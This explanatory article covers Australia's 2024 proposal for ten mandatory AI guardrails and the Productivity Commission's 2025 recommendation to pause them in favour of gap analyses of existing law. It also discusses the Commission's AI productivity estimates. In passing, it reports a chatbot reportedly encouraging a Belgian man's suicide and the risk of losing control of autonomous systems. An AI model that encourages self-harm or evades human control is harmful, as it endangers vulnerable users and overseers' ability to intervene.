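# Australia's Productivity Commission and the 2024 proposal for mandatory AI guardrails

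## What did the 2024 proposals paper propose, and why?

The mandatory AI guardrails were ten legal duties that the Australian Government considered imposing on organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) in high-risk settings. In September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the duties in a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, and put 16 consultation questions to the public. The paper offered three ways of turning the guardrails into law and left the choice open.

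The Department of Industry, Science and Resources develops policy for the government and ran the "Safe and responsible AI" process from 2023. The Productivity Commission is an independent statutory body that advises the government on economic and social policy but does not make laws. In August 2025, the Commission called for a pause on the guardrails.

### From discussion paper to proposals paper

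The process began on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper. Its purpose was "to identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape", as quoted by the law firm Cornwalls in *Mind the Gap* (2023). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

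The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, released on 17 January 2024, recorded broad agreement among submissions that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups, however, preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. The government concluded that existing laws do not adequately prevent AI harms before they occur, and that an AI-specific response "may be needed".

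Some submitters had asked for technology-neutral regulation, meaning rules that govern conduct or harm regardless of the technology involved. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024), told clients that the government would take this approach. But the interim response itself describes technology neutrality as a request from submitters and does not include it in the five principles that the government adopted to guide its work.

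In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, promised three immediate steps: a voluntary safety standard, work on voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and an expert group to help develop options for mandatory guardrails. The AI Expert Group first met on 2 February 2024 and had a term of less than five months. In *New artificial intelligence expert group*, Husic (2024) listed twelve members with backgrounds in law, ethics, technical standards, computing and Indigenous cultural rights, and none of the biographies he gave mentions economics.

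Accounts of the group's influence differ. ADM+S, a research centre with three members in the group, credited it with leading the development of the proposal in *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024). The group's terms of reference, which the Copyright Agency quoted in *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), gave it an advisory role, and the department also described it as advisory.

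On 5 September 2024 the government published the proposals paper, a survey of business practice, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). According to the law firm Allens, in *Moving towards responsible AI* (2024), 78 per cent of the organisations surveyed believed their AI systems matched Australia's AI Ethics Principles, a voluntary code from 2019, but only 29 per cent had put matching practices in place. Comments on the proposals closed on 4 October. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, counted 275 published submissions by mid-October.

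### The case for acting

Many technologies cause harm without having a statute of their own, so the department listed eight features to explain why AI was different. AI systems can act autonomously, with no person involved at any stage of a decision. They process data and distribute results at a speed and scale that people cannot match, so a poorly designed system can disadvantage whole groups once many organisations use it. The most advanced models are also opaque, which makes it harder for people to contest decisions, for managers to oversee the system and for regulators to find evidence. The other five features were general cognitive capability, the ability to learn and adapt, realistic output, versatility and ubiquity.

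Most of the evidence of harm came from particular cases. Amazon had scrapped a hiring program that favoured men. In a 2019 study, a facial recognition system falsely matched African American faces up to 100 times more often than Caucasian ones. Almost 150,000 new pornographic deepfake videos appeared on the 40 most popular sites for such material in the first three quarters of 2023. Most of the named incidents happened overseas. Exceptions included the reported online sale of fake First Nations art made with AI tools trained on artists' work without permission. These cases show that the harms are real, but they are weaker evidence that Australian law could not have dealt with them. The department conceded that it remained unclear how likely people were to lose control of more autonomous systems and how severe the harm would be.

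The department accepted that many Australian laws already cover AI, including privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination, corporations and online safety law, and sector rules for things like medical devices and financial services. But it argued that many of these laws bind the deployer, an organisation that supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, while few bind the developer, who designs, builds, trains or adapts the model. The developer may be the only party that knows what went into the training data or can fix a fault at its source. Existing law also tends to offer remedies after harm has occurred. A job applicant who suspects discrimination may have a right to sue but no practical way to prove how the software ranked her. Many older statutes also assume that a human made the decision.

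The department's own case study shows that existing law could already impose preventive duties for AI where a regulator had suitable powers. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had registered a code for search engines that covers AI-generated child sexual abuse and terrorist material. The code came into force in March 2024. A further standard, due to take effect that December, would place duties on the highest-risk consumer services that generate content. The department argued, however, that such powers are uneven and that working sector by sector was already producing gaps and inconsistent protection. The size of those gaps was still under study. The 2024–25 Budget had provided $4.2 million for work to clarify and strengthen existing laws, with reviews in health care, consumer and copyright law, and the health department had not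 yet finished checking whether current legislation covers the extra risks of AI.

The department argued for preventive (ex ante) rules, which an organisation must meet before harm occurs and often before it sells a product. It reasoned that AI harms can spread quickly, that some could be catastrophic, and that they can affect whole groups or society rather than one person who could sue. It also argued that litigation is slow and costly, and that people cannot always be expected to negotiate their own safety. Australia already requires safety checks on medicines and medical devices before they reach the market. The department also quoted a warning in an international scientific report on advanced AI that regulatory fixes made after the event might be outdated by the time they arrived.

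That last argument also counts against preventive rules, because they go out of date too. Submissions in 2023 had warned against tying regulation too rigidly to the current state of the technology. In response, the department proposed to keep the guardrails broad, revise them over time and let technical standards supply much of the detail.

The department also made an economic case, arguing that low public trust was slowing AI adoption and that clear rules would give customers and businesses more confidence. It said aligning with the European Union and Canada would spare exporters from conflicting requirements. The department did not estimate how much the guardrails would increase adoption. It described a risk-based approach as consistent with the findings of the Commission's 2023 report on data and digital technology, citing the report for the principle of matching regulation to risk, not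 for the ten guardrails.

### What would count as high-risk

The guardrails would apply only to high-risk AI, a category with two ways in. One depends on how an organisation intends to use a system, or could foresee others using it. The department proposed six principles for judging such uses:

- the risk to a person's human rights, under Australian law and Australia's international obligations
- the risk to a person's physical or mental health or safety
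- the risk of adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
- the risk to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- the risk to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law
- the severity and extent of all these effects

Whether a system is high-risk would depend mainly on the severity of the potential harm, since almost any business software could affect one of the other interests in some way. An organisation would consider how many people a system might harm, who they are, how likely the harm is and whether safeguards reduce it. A program that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, while one that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Automated rostering could be high-risk if, say, it ignored employees' caring duties. The risk also depends on how a technology is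 used. Facial recognition is harmless enough for unlocking a phone but may be high-risk when it controls access to government services.

The EU and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement. A list is easier to apply, but it can cover trivial uses within a sensitive field. Principles avoid that problem but leave each organisation to classify its own system. The department preferred principles but asked whether a list would give more certainty and whether Australia should ban some uses outright. It proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

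The department also proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can be used or adapted for many purposes. The department proposed to cover them all because nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and by the time a danger becomes apparent, it may be too late to prevent harm.

The department introduced this category as covering "only" advanced, highly capable models, but its definition has no capability test and would include small models as well as the most powerful ones. In its consultation questions, the department asked whether every general-purpose model should be covered, or whether a technical threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS" would be a better test. These figures correspond to thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, both of which count the total number of arithmetic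 operations used to train a model. (The department's glossary instead defines FLOPS as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed.) Other options were advice from a scientific panel or a case-by-case assessment against the six principles.

### The ten guardrails

In plain words, an organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, showing who is responsible and how the organisation will comply
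2. run a process for finding and reducing risks
3. protect the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell people when AI helps make decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI and when content comes from AI
7. give affected people a way to challenge the system's use or results
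8. share information about the system with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance
10. carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the other requirements

The department wanted each duty to fall on whoever could best control the risk. Developers would be responsible for training and design, and deployers for the setting in which they used the system. But the draft definition of a developer includes anyone who "adapts" a model, so a company that adjusts a purchased model to suit its own business might take on a developer's obligations. The department asked how much a deployer should be able to adapt a model before being treated as a developer.

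**Testing** would begin before a system reached the market. Developers would measure performance against specific, objective criteria suited to the intended use. For example, the maker of a facial recognition system would check its accuracy for different social groups. Developers of general-purpose models would also have to conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous capabilities. Testing would continue after release because a model's performance can drift, and deployers would watch for new risks in daily use.

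The **human oversight** guardrail would allow systems to run without a person approving every output, because the department recognised that real-time involvement may be impractical and can even make a system less reliable. In those cases, developers should design the system so that someone can review what it did and reverse a decision. Deployers would need to give their staff the skills to judge the output and understand the model's limits. This is a sensible compromise for decisions a bank can undo, such as a loan refusal, but it offers less protection where the harm is immediate and permanent.

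Deployers would be responsible for handling **challenges by affected people**. They would set up an internal complaints process, make someone responsible for intervening, and give complainants enough information to make a meaningful challenge. This depends on the duty to inform people, because they can't contest an automated decision without knowing that one took place. Existing rights under consumer and administrative law would continue to apply.

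The record-keeping guardrail would support many of the others. Organisations would keep a file on each system describing its design, testing, training data, human oversight, limitations and risk controls, and regulators could ask to see it. The department suggested letting smaller firms keep less detailed documents because paperwork burdens them most. The guardrail would also separately require any organisation training large, state-of-the-art general-purpose models with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities to disclose those training runs to the Australian Government. The department reasoned that the computing power behind a model can be a significant predictor of risk, but it set no numerical trigger for disclosure. It also did not explain how the duty would reach training abroad, although it noted elsewhere that most highly capable models come from outside Australia.

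**Conformity assessment** would require an organisation to show that it complied with the other nine duties before placing a high-risk system on the market. It would have to repeat the assessment periodically, and after retraining or any other change that significantly affected compliance. An organisation that passed would receive a certificate it could show the public. The department left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a government body would do the assessment. Outside assessment would mean more scrutiny, but the department was not sure Australia had enough qualified assessors. Self-assessment would be easier to arrange, but some submissions in 2023 had warned that organisations assessing themselves would underestimate their risks.

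### The voluntary standard

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard also has ten guardrails, and the first nine closely match the mandatory ones. In the tenth, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources replaced conformity assessment with a request that organisations engage with stakeholders and evaluate their needs, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The department treated better records, testing and transparency as preparation for formal assessment later.

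The standard was broader than the proposed law in that it applied to all organisations in the AI supply chain, not only those with high-risk systems. Its guidance was mainly for deployers, who make up most of the Australian businesses involved with AI and had told the department that they most needed help. It included advice on procurement, so that a deployer could use contracts to hold its suppliers to the guardrails. The next version was to add more complex guidance for developers. The department said the standard "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like", so a company that adopted it in 2024 was preparing for rules that might never become law. The department replaced it with simpler guidance in October 2025.

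### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department set out three legal options. The most cautious was to amend existing laws sector by sector. Agencies would review the legislation in their own fields and add guardrails where they found gaps, much as the British government under Rishi Sunak had relied on existing regulators. Businesses and regulators already know these laws. This option also allows for gradual learning, fits rules to their context and limits duplication for firms that work in a single sector. But agencies might define AI differently or give reform a low priority, and a firm active in several sectors could face inconsistent requirements. Preventive duties would be possible only where a sector's law already allowed for them. The department also expected this option to take longer to cover the whole economy.

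Framework legislation was the middle option. Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in a single statute, but the provisions would have no force until amendments to other laws activated them. Existing regulators would then enforce them using their existing penalties. This would create common definitions across the economy, and make it easier to align with other countries and harder for companies to exploit differences between laws. However, it would not expand the powers in existing laws, so developers could remain uncovered where those laws bind only deployers. It would also require many agencies to change their legislation at about the same time.

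The most far-reaching option was an Australian AI Act with enforceable duties of its own and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The Act would apply the same definitions and enforcement across the economy, regulate developers directly and build expertise in one place. The drawbacks were added complexity, possible overlap with other laws, the need to coordinate several regulators, and the time and money needed to establish the new role.

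To limit the overlap, the department considered excluding sectors with adequate rules. The AI Act would set a baseline, and a sector's own law would take precedence where it met or exceeded that baseline. The main example was medical device software, which the Therapeutic Goods Administration already regulates. Canada's draft AI law left medical devices out for the same reason. Agencies and regulators could agree on further exclusions, and Parliament could tailor the duties for national security or law enforcement.

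The department did not name a preferred option, but its reasoning favoured an AI Act. It mainly criticised existing law for seldom reaching developers before harm occurs, and only a new Act would reliably fix that. It acknowledged that sector-by-sector reform might need parts of the other two options to introduce preventive duties comprehensively. Its criticisms of an AI Act were milder, and it expected "good legislative design" to address duplication and poor coordination. It did not estimate what any option would cost business.

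## What did the Productivity Commission recommend instead?

The Commission recommended that the government first find the gaps in how existing law deals with AI, then fix those gaps, and write AI-specific rules only for the risks that remained. In August 2025 it also asked the government to pause the mandatory guardrails in the meantime. The Commission and the department both wanted regulation to match risk, and the department had cited the Commission's 2023 report in support of that principle. They disagreed about whether the government knew enough about the gaps in existing law to start writing new duties.

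### The Commission's position in 2024

The Productivity Commission had made most of the argument before the department published the proposals paper. The second paper of its *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) described many AI harms as "old wine in new bottles". One example, taken from the EU's AI Act, was a system that plays inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already limits driving hours, so an employer who used such a system would be breaking the law anyway.

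The Commission wanted governments to compare the risk of an AI system with what would happen without it. A self-driving car, for example, should be compared with a competent human driver, not with a world with no road deaths. The Commission also wanted governments to add rules only where the benefits were likely to outweigh the drawbacks, including the research that regulation prevents.

The Productivity Commission was already calling technology-specific rules a "last resort" because they soon become obsolete. It suggested reviewing each rule after about five years and removing any that no longer had a purpose. The Commission did not expect industry to regulate itself. It thought voluntary codes were weak and warned that established companies could use them to delay stronger rules.

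The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), a submission to the department's consultation that October, applied this thinking to the guardrails. The Commission agreed with the department that high-risk AI was better defined by principles than by a list. For general-purpose models, it preferred to wait and see which harms emerged. It ruled out an Australian AI Act, expecting overlap between regulators and years of uncertainty while courts worked out what the Act meant in different fields. It saw more merit in changing existing laws sector by sector, was willing to consider framework legislation, and did not ask for a pause.

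### The draft recommendations

In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Commission to find reforms that would raise productivity and to estimate their benefits where possible. The Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) first came out as an interim report in August 2025, with three draft recommendations on AI regulation.

The first recommendation was to complete the "gap analyses", which review whether existing law covers the extra risk that AI creates in a given use. Agencies would finish and publish the reviews already under way, act on the results, and immediately start any that were missing. The health department and the Therapeutic Goods Administration had finished theirs, but the Treasury had not yet published its review of consumer law.

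The commission's second recommendation was to make AI-specific regulation a last resort. The government should consider it only for uses of AI where existing frameworks cannot be adapted enough to handle the problem and a technology-neutral rule is not feasible.

The third recommendation was to pause all steps towards mandating the guardrails until the reviews were complete. Even then, the government should apply the guardrails only to harms that passed the last-resort test. Elsewhere in the interim report, the Commission said the pause should last until the government had also acted on the reviews. It called the work urgent but proposed no deadline, so the pause could have lasted until the slowest agency finished.

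This went further than the Commission's position ten months earlier, because the pause covered every legal route to the guardrails, including the two it had preferred. Its alternative still resembled the department's sector-by-sector option, but the department would have filled any gaps with guardrails, while the Commission wanted each agency to look for the cheapest adequate fix.

The Productivity Commission gave agencies a sequence of questions, which comes down to this:

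1. How do people use AI in this field, or how will they soon, and does it make serious harm more likely than it would be without AI?
2. Who can influence that risk?
3. Does existing law deal with it adequately, and can regulators enforce that law when AI is involved?
4. If not, would clearer guidance, stronger enforcement or an amendment close the gap?
5. If a gap remains, would a new technology-neutral rule do more good than harm, without adding much to what major economies already require?
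6. If no such rule would work, is an AI-specific one justified?

High-risk uses would fall into three classes, depending on the answers. Existing law can handle some uses, perhaps after amendment, and the Commission suggested privacy as an example. A new technology-neutral rule can handle others. The Commission's example was the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024, which bans sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The remaining uses need AI-specific law. The Commission named none of these, leaving them to be identified through the gap analyses.

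The Commission objected that the guardrails would apply to all three classes, although other law could "by definition" deal with the first two. That is true only because of how the Commission defined the classes, and nobody had established how many uses belong in each. The boundaries between the classes are also not firm. The deepfake law amended the existing Criminal Code, so it could just as well be an example of adapting existing law. It also applies to people who share the images, not to the design of image-generating software, whereas the department wanted rules that covered developers.

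### What changed in the final report

The Commission submitted its final report on 10 December 2025, and it was released on 19 December. The report no longer included the separate recommendation to pause the guardrails. By then the government had published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws, and the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) called the guardrails a "previous proposal".

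However, the Commission still wanted the gap analyses finished before the government considered any economy-wide AI law, and called them a "prerequisite" for designing and introducing AI-specific regulation, including the guardrails. It also now named the guardrails and the EU's AI Act in the last-resort recommendation. A government that followed the final report therefore could not simply resume work on the guardrails where it had left off.

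The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney had suggested, as a compromise, a quick, high-level gap analysis while work on the guardrails continued. The Productivity Commission replied that the guardrails as originally proposed would still have been designed without the reviews' findings. This is a fair criticism of the 2024 draft but a weaker one of the Institute's suggestion, because the department could have revised the draft as the findings came in.

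The Commission made the last-resort test easier to pass in its final report. The interim report would have let the government consider an AI-specific rule only where a technology-neutral one was "not feasible". Under the final report, it was enough that a technology-neutral rule "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". The change matters because a general rule can nearly always be written, even where it would do little good. The Commission's example of a justified technology-specific rule was the design standards that vehicle models must meet before import, so it did not oppose pre-sale checks in principle.

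It also replaced the three classes of use with four kinds of legal gap:

- **New or previously rare harms.** Deepfake sexual images are the example, and the Commission would try a technology-neutral rule first.
- **Laws that may not apply when AI is involved.** The Treasury, whose review was now complete, had found that the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law might need amending to clarify who is responsible in an AI supply chain.
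- **Laws that apply, but to a harm AI makes much more common.** Fraud is one case. Better enforcement or higher penalties come first, and AI-specific law is possible if they fail.
- **Laws under which AI makes liability hard to establish.** It may be unclear whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible, or impossible to show how an opaque system caused the harm.

The last of these is close to the department's case for acting. The Productivity Commission accepted that the guardrails might solve some liability problems, but considered them too rigid as a general solution. It wanted the reviews to show which laws needed guardrails.

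The Commission also changed its account of other countries. In August it had described AI-specific regulation as "still rare". By December it had checked all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, counting American states separately, and it now described a lack of consensus. Places that had passed broad AI laws produced about 35 per cent of the group's GDP, those with narrow laws 16 per cent, and those with none 49 per cent.

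### The productivity estimates

The Commission based its economic case on how much Australia stood to gain from AI. It estimated that AI would probably raise multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by more than 2.3 per cent over a decade. Estimates in the studies it reviewed ranged from 0.5 to 13 per cent.

The Commission started from the lowest of these estimates, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and changed two of his assumptions. The method multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average gain within that share.

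| Step | Acemoglu | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision at 2022 computing prices, in which each firm had to build its own system. The Productivity Commission assumed that half of adoption would involve custom systems, with 50 per cent of them profitable as computing costs fell. It assumed the other half would involve ready-made products sold to many firms, with 90 per cent profitable, which gives an average of 70 per cent.

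The Commission also changed the assumption about what AI saves. Both estimates assume that AI cuts the labour needed for an affected task by 21.5 per cent. Acemoglu counted only the saving on wages, which make up a little over half of income. The Commission assumed that half of uses would save capital too. For example, if eight programmers can do the work of ten, the firm needs fewer laptops and less office space.

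The higher adoption rate accounts for most of the increase, and alone would lift Acemoglu's result to about 1.6 per cent. The even splits behind both changes are judgements rather than measurements, though the Commission regarded them as conservative and noted that much of the evidence came from older, weaker AI models. It also acknowledged "considerable uncertainty" about the size of the gain.

The Commission converted the 2.3 per cent gain into a labour productivity gain by dividing it by labour's share of income, 0.53, which gives about 4.3 per cent. This step allows for the extra investment that higher productivity brings. A 4.3 per cent increase in Australia's 2023–24 GDP of $2.67 trillion is about $116 billion, or $4,400 per person. This is the increase in a single year's output once the gains have arrived, not a ten-year total, although the Commission described it as extra GDP "over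 the next decade". At the bottom of the range, a gain of 0.5 per cent would be worth about $26 billion.

This calculation does not include the cost of regulation or compare an economy with the guardrails to one without them, so it cannot show how much of the $116 billion they would put at risk. The department had not costed the guardrails either. The Commission tried to estimate the cost of complying with privacy law, and put it at roughly $2 billion a year for about 10,000 larger businesses. Its AI productivity figures show why unnecessary barriers to adoption could be expensive, but not whether the guardrails would have been such a barrier.

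### A CV-screening tool under both schemes

A retailer might buy a program from a software company to rank job applicants and help decide whom to interview. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that some tools of this kind had discriminated by ethnicity or gender. The cause could be biased training data, the way the data was set up, or the outcome the system was trained to produce, which are largely the developer's choices rather than the retailer's.

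The Commission used discrimination against job applicants to explain technology neutrality, though it did not analyse a CV-screening tool. It argued that the law should address the discrimination itself, not only an employer's reckless use of AI. The table applies each scheme to the example.

| When | Mandatory guardrails | Commission's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The developer checks its data, tests the tool for bias, documents the results and shows that it complies. | The developer has no new AI-specific duty. General law, such as consumer law and negligence, still applies. |
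| Before first use | The retailer makes someone accountable, assesses the risks, trains staff to oversee the tool and arranges to tell applicants about it. | The retailer must comply with discrimination and privacy law, as it would with any other way of hiring. |
| During use | Both monitor the tool and keep records. The retailer handles complaints, and a major change such as retraining triggers a new conformity assessment. | The same general law applies. Applicants can complain or sue, and regulators can investigate within their powers. |
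| After a gap analysis | The duties are already in force, though the government could revise them. | New duties follow only if the review finds a gap, starting with guidance, enforcement or amendments to existing law. |

The guardrails could therefore reveal bias in a tool before it rejected anyone. But every developer and employer using such a tool would have to do the paperwork, even if the tool was fairer than the recruiters it replaced. The Commission's comparison with human decisions would take that fairness into account. However, a flaw in a popular program can affect applicants across a whole industry, whereas a human recruiter's prejudice affects only one employer's applicants.

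Timing was uncertain under both schemes. The guardrails needed legislation, and the department had set no start date. Under the Commission's approach, existing law would continue to apply, and any improvement would wait for a review. The three completed reviews the Commission listed covered health care, therapeutic goods and consumer law, not discrimination in hiring. Until the law changed, an applicant who suspected the program of bias would have the same rights as before.

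## Do the Commission's objections to the guardrails hold up?

In its interim report, the Productivity Commission accepted the guardrails as advice. It called them reasonable risk management for many organisations and very useful for small businesses without their own procedures. It noted that many larger organisations, including Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank, already did something similar. It objected to making the guardrails compulsory, and some of its reasons are better than others.

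### Duplication

The Commission's main objection was that, if the guardrails became law, companies would have to prove compliance with two sets of rules, at extra cost and with no change in the outcome. Its example was medical devices. In 2025 the Therapeutic Goods Administration reviewed its own rules and found that those for medical devices had close parallels to all ten guardrails. A company that legally sells an AI-based medical device in Australia therefore probably meets the aims of the guardrails already.

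Part of the proposals paper supports this. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the guardrails would not replace any existing obligation or exempt companies from one. But its sector-by-sector option would have added guardrails only where they were missing, and the department had suggested excluding medical device software from an AI Act. The double burden would therefore arise mainly if Parliament passed an AI Act without this exclusion. The Commission did not mention the suggested exclusion when it gave its example.

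The exclusion was only a possibility, though, and somebody would have to compare each sector's law with the guardrails before deciding what to exclude. The department planned a "mapping exercise" for this purpose, which is close to a gap analysis. The Commission was right that this work had to come before the final text of any law, but the department could have done it while drafting the rest.

Medical devices also suit the Commission's argument unusually well, because Australia already checks them before sale. The regulator's finding does not show that the law covers hiring software as thoroughly. Banking may be a closer match. Westpac told the department in 2024 that financial companies already faced extensive requirements, many of which applied to AI, and the department agreed that such industries had a range of relevant obligations. The Commission quoted Westpac but did not compare banking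 rules with the guardrails one by one.

### General-purpose models

The Commission also objected to classifying general-purpose models above some threshold of capability as high-risk by default. That could cover common chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, however well existing law dealt with their risks. The department's wording was loose, but it went further than the Commission described, proposing to cover all general-purpose models and offering a threshold only as an alternative. The objection is therefore stronger against the actual proposal than against the Commission's account of it.

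The thresholds the department mentioned, 10^25 and 10^26, are for the total number of operations used in training, however long training takes. A cluster of computers performing 10^18 operations a second would reach 10^25 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and 10^26 after a little over three years.

In a footnote, the Productivity Commission instead described FLOPS as the number of calculations a system can perform in a second, and inferred that a system with more FLOPS can complete more complex tasks. The department's glossary contains the same mistake. It matters for judging how far the rule would reach, because the speed of the machine that runs a chatbot does not show whether the chatbot's training exceeded the threshold.

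Even when read correctly, the threshold is a crude test. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argued in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) to the department that using the EU's figure of 10^25 conflates computing capacity with risk, and that the figure may soon be obsolete. It also opposed treating all general-purpose models as high-risk, since many, such as small language models in non-critical applications, do low-risk work.

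The Department of Industry, Science and Resources pointed out that it is hard to foresee every use of a model and that seemingly harmless chatbots can do serious damage. It cited a Belgian man who reportedly ended his life in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him. Such harm is a reason to impose duties on some chatbots, but hardly to apply all ten guardrails to every model. The EU had found a middle way, with minimum duties for all general-purpose models and further ones for those that pose "systemic risk", which it judges by several measures, including a model's performance on tests and its number of users. The department described the EU's scheme and asked whether a subset of the guardrails might suffice for some models. The Commission's objection was a good reason to narrow the draft, and the consultation left room to do so.

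### Uncertainty and investment

The Commission warned that the threat of regulation alone can put companies off investing, and it quoted several businesses in support. The AIIA told the inquiry that unfinished lawmaking had created a "wait-and-see" effect and dampened investment. MYOB, a business software company, wanted to know where the guardrails legislation stood, when it might arrive, who in the supply chain would carry the legal risk and what would count as high-risk. Montu, a healthcare company, said that unclear guidelines and liability rules had led to hesitancy in adopting AI. Its main fear was overreach, but it added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". Westpac had warned the department that overly burdensome rules would harm innovation and make it harder for Australia to compete.

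Only some of this is a complaint about the guardrails. Much of it is about uncertainty over what the government would do, which the government could have ended by passing a law or dropping the idea. A pause would have left most of MYOB's questions unanswered.

The AIIA's own position had shifted. The AIIA (2024) said it had actively participated in the government's expert group, and on the day the proposals paper came out it urged ministers to enact the guardrails as quickly as possible and aim to do so before the next election, arguing that this would give the industry "confidence and certainty". A month later it opposed an AI Act as heavy-handed and asked for a narrow framework instead. By 2025 it was telling the Commission that it supported using existing frameworks, with any new laws confined to high-risk uses. It disliked uncertainty throughout, but the government could not tell from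 that alone how to resolve it.

The Commission admitted that it was difficult to know how far these concerns had reduced investment, because there was little evidence comparing Australia with similar countries. The figures it did have were mixed:

- In a survey of 21 countries that Ipsos conducted for Google, 49 per cent of Australians had used AI in the past year, against an average of 48 per cent.
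- The World Bank ranked Australia in the top ten for visits to ChatGPT per person in March 2024.
- Deloitte found that AI use in Australia was below the average for Asia and the Pacific.
- PwC found that demand for AI skills in job advertisements had grown 36 per cent more slowly than its global benchmark.

None of these figures isolates the effect of regulation, let alone of a proposal that was not yet law.

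The Commission thought that new rules might raise uncertainty, since they could overlap with old ones and might need testing in court. It wanted the government to declare a strong preference for existing frameworks and technology-neutral rules, perhaps in a further discussion paper, so that businesses could treat a costly economy-wide AI law as unlikely. The declaration was a sensible idea because it would have given companies something to plan around. Pausing the guardrails is harder to defend as a way to reduce uncertainty. Companies would still have been waiting for a decision, with no deadline and with AI-specific law still available as a last resort.

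In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) argued on behalf of the Human Technology Institute that a long review would prolong the uncertainty. They cited research by their institute and the e61 Institute, then unpublished, which found that companies put off AI investments when they cannot predict the rules. The same research gives the Commission some support. It found that detailed AI-specific law was unlikely to provide lasting certainty because the technology changes too fast, and it favoured a mostly technology-neutral approach. It also found a drawback to doing too little nationally, since the states may step in. New South Wales and Victoria were already reforming their workplace surveillance laws.

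### Old risks and new duties

The Commission argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People forged images and manipulated public opinion long before AI, which mainly makes both cheaper and easier to do on a large scale. The Commission wanted regulation to address that additional risk. It drew a parallel with copyright, where earlier technologies had also made copying much easier. In most cases, governments had adapted copyright law or enforced it better, without having to regulate computers or software.

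The Department of Industry, Science and Resources agreed that AI often amplifies existing risks, such as bias. Its stronger argument was that existing law rarely applies to developers, who may be the only ones able to fix a fault. Developers may therefore need new duties even when the harm is not new. The Commission partly accepted this argument, since it told agencies to ask who can influence each risk. But it did not show that existing law applied to developers outside well-regulated fields such as medical devices.

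Copyright is also only a partly reassuring precedent. As the Commission noted, Australian copyright law does not apply to copying done abroad, so it does not cover the training of a model overseas. Most of the guardrails would have applied to systems that companies place on the Australian market or use in Australia, wherever the training took place.

Davis and colleagues agreed in principle that regulation should focus on additional risk, but warned against using this as a reason to overlook long-standing problems that AI makes worse. They also thought some risks might be new, such as people losing skills because they rely too heavily on language models. They complained that the Commission had estimated the gains from AI but not the cost of its harms, and suggested that AI might add about $500 million a year to scam losses. They based this on figures showing that Australians lost $2.7 billion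 to scams in 2023 and over $2 billion in 2024, and that losses rose by more than 25 per cent in early 2025, a rise that a news report attributed to AI. The estimate is very rough because it attributes the whole rise to AI, even though reported losses had fallen by almost 26 per cent in 2024, when AI tools were already in wide use.

Their other main example was Robodebt, an Australian Government scheme that used a crude algorithm to issue debt notices to welfare recipients. The government expected it to save $1.7 billion but ended up paying $2.4 billion to the people affected. As they acknowledged, Robodebt was not an AI system. Guardrails that applied only to AI would not have covered it, but a general law on automated decisions could have. The example therefore supports the Commission's case for technology-neutral rules more than it weakens that case, although it also shows how expensive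 it can be to act only after harm has occurred.

### Australia as a "regulation taker"

Australia imports much of its AI, and most of its own developers want to sell overseas. The Commission concluded that the country should be a "regulation taker", fitting its rules to those of larger economies. In August 2025 it thought this counted against the guardrails, because AI-specific law was still rare. It supported this with a table of four examples:

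| Place | The Commission's account in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act in force since August 2024 and taking effect in stages. Media reports suggested that some parts might be paused. |
| United States | No national law. Some states had their own, including a Californian law requiring developers to disclose information about training data. |
| Canada | The proposed Act stalled in parliament before the 2025 election. |
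| Japan | A new Act set out mostly goals, with no penalties. |

The table weakens the department's case in one important respect. The department had modelled its version of an AI Act mainly on Canada's bill and had promised exporters consistency with Canada and the EU, but the comparison with Canada no longer held. However, "rare" was an overstatement, as the Commission's own December count of OECD members showed.

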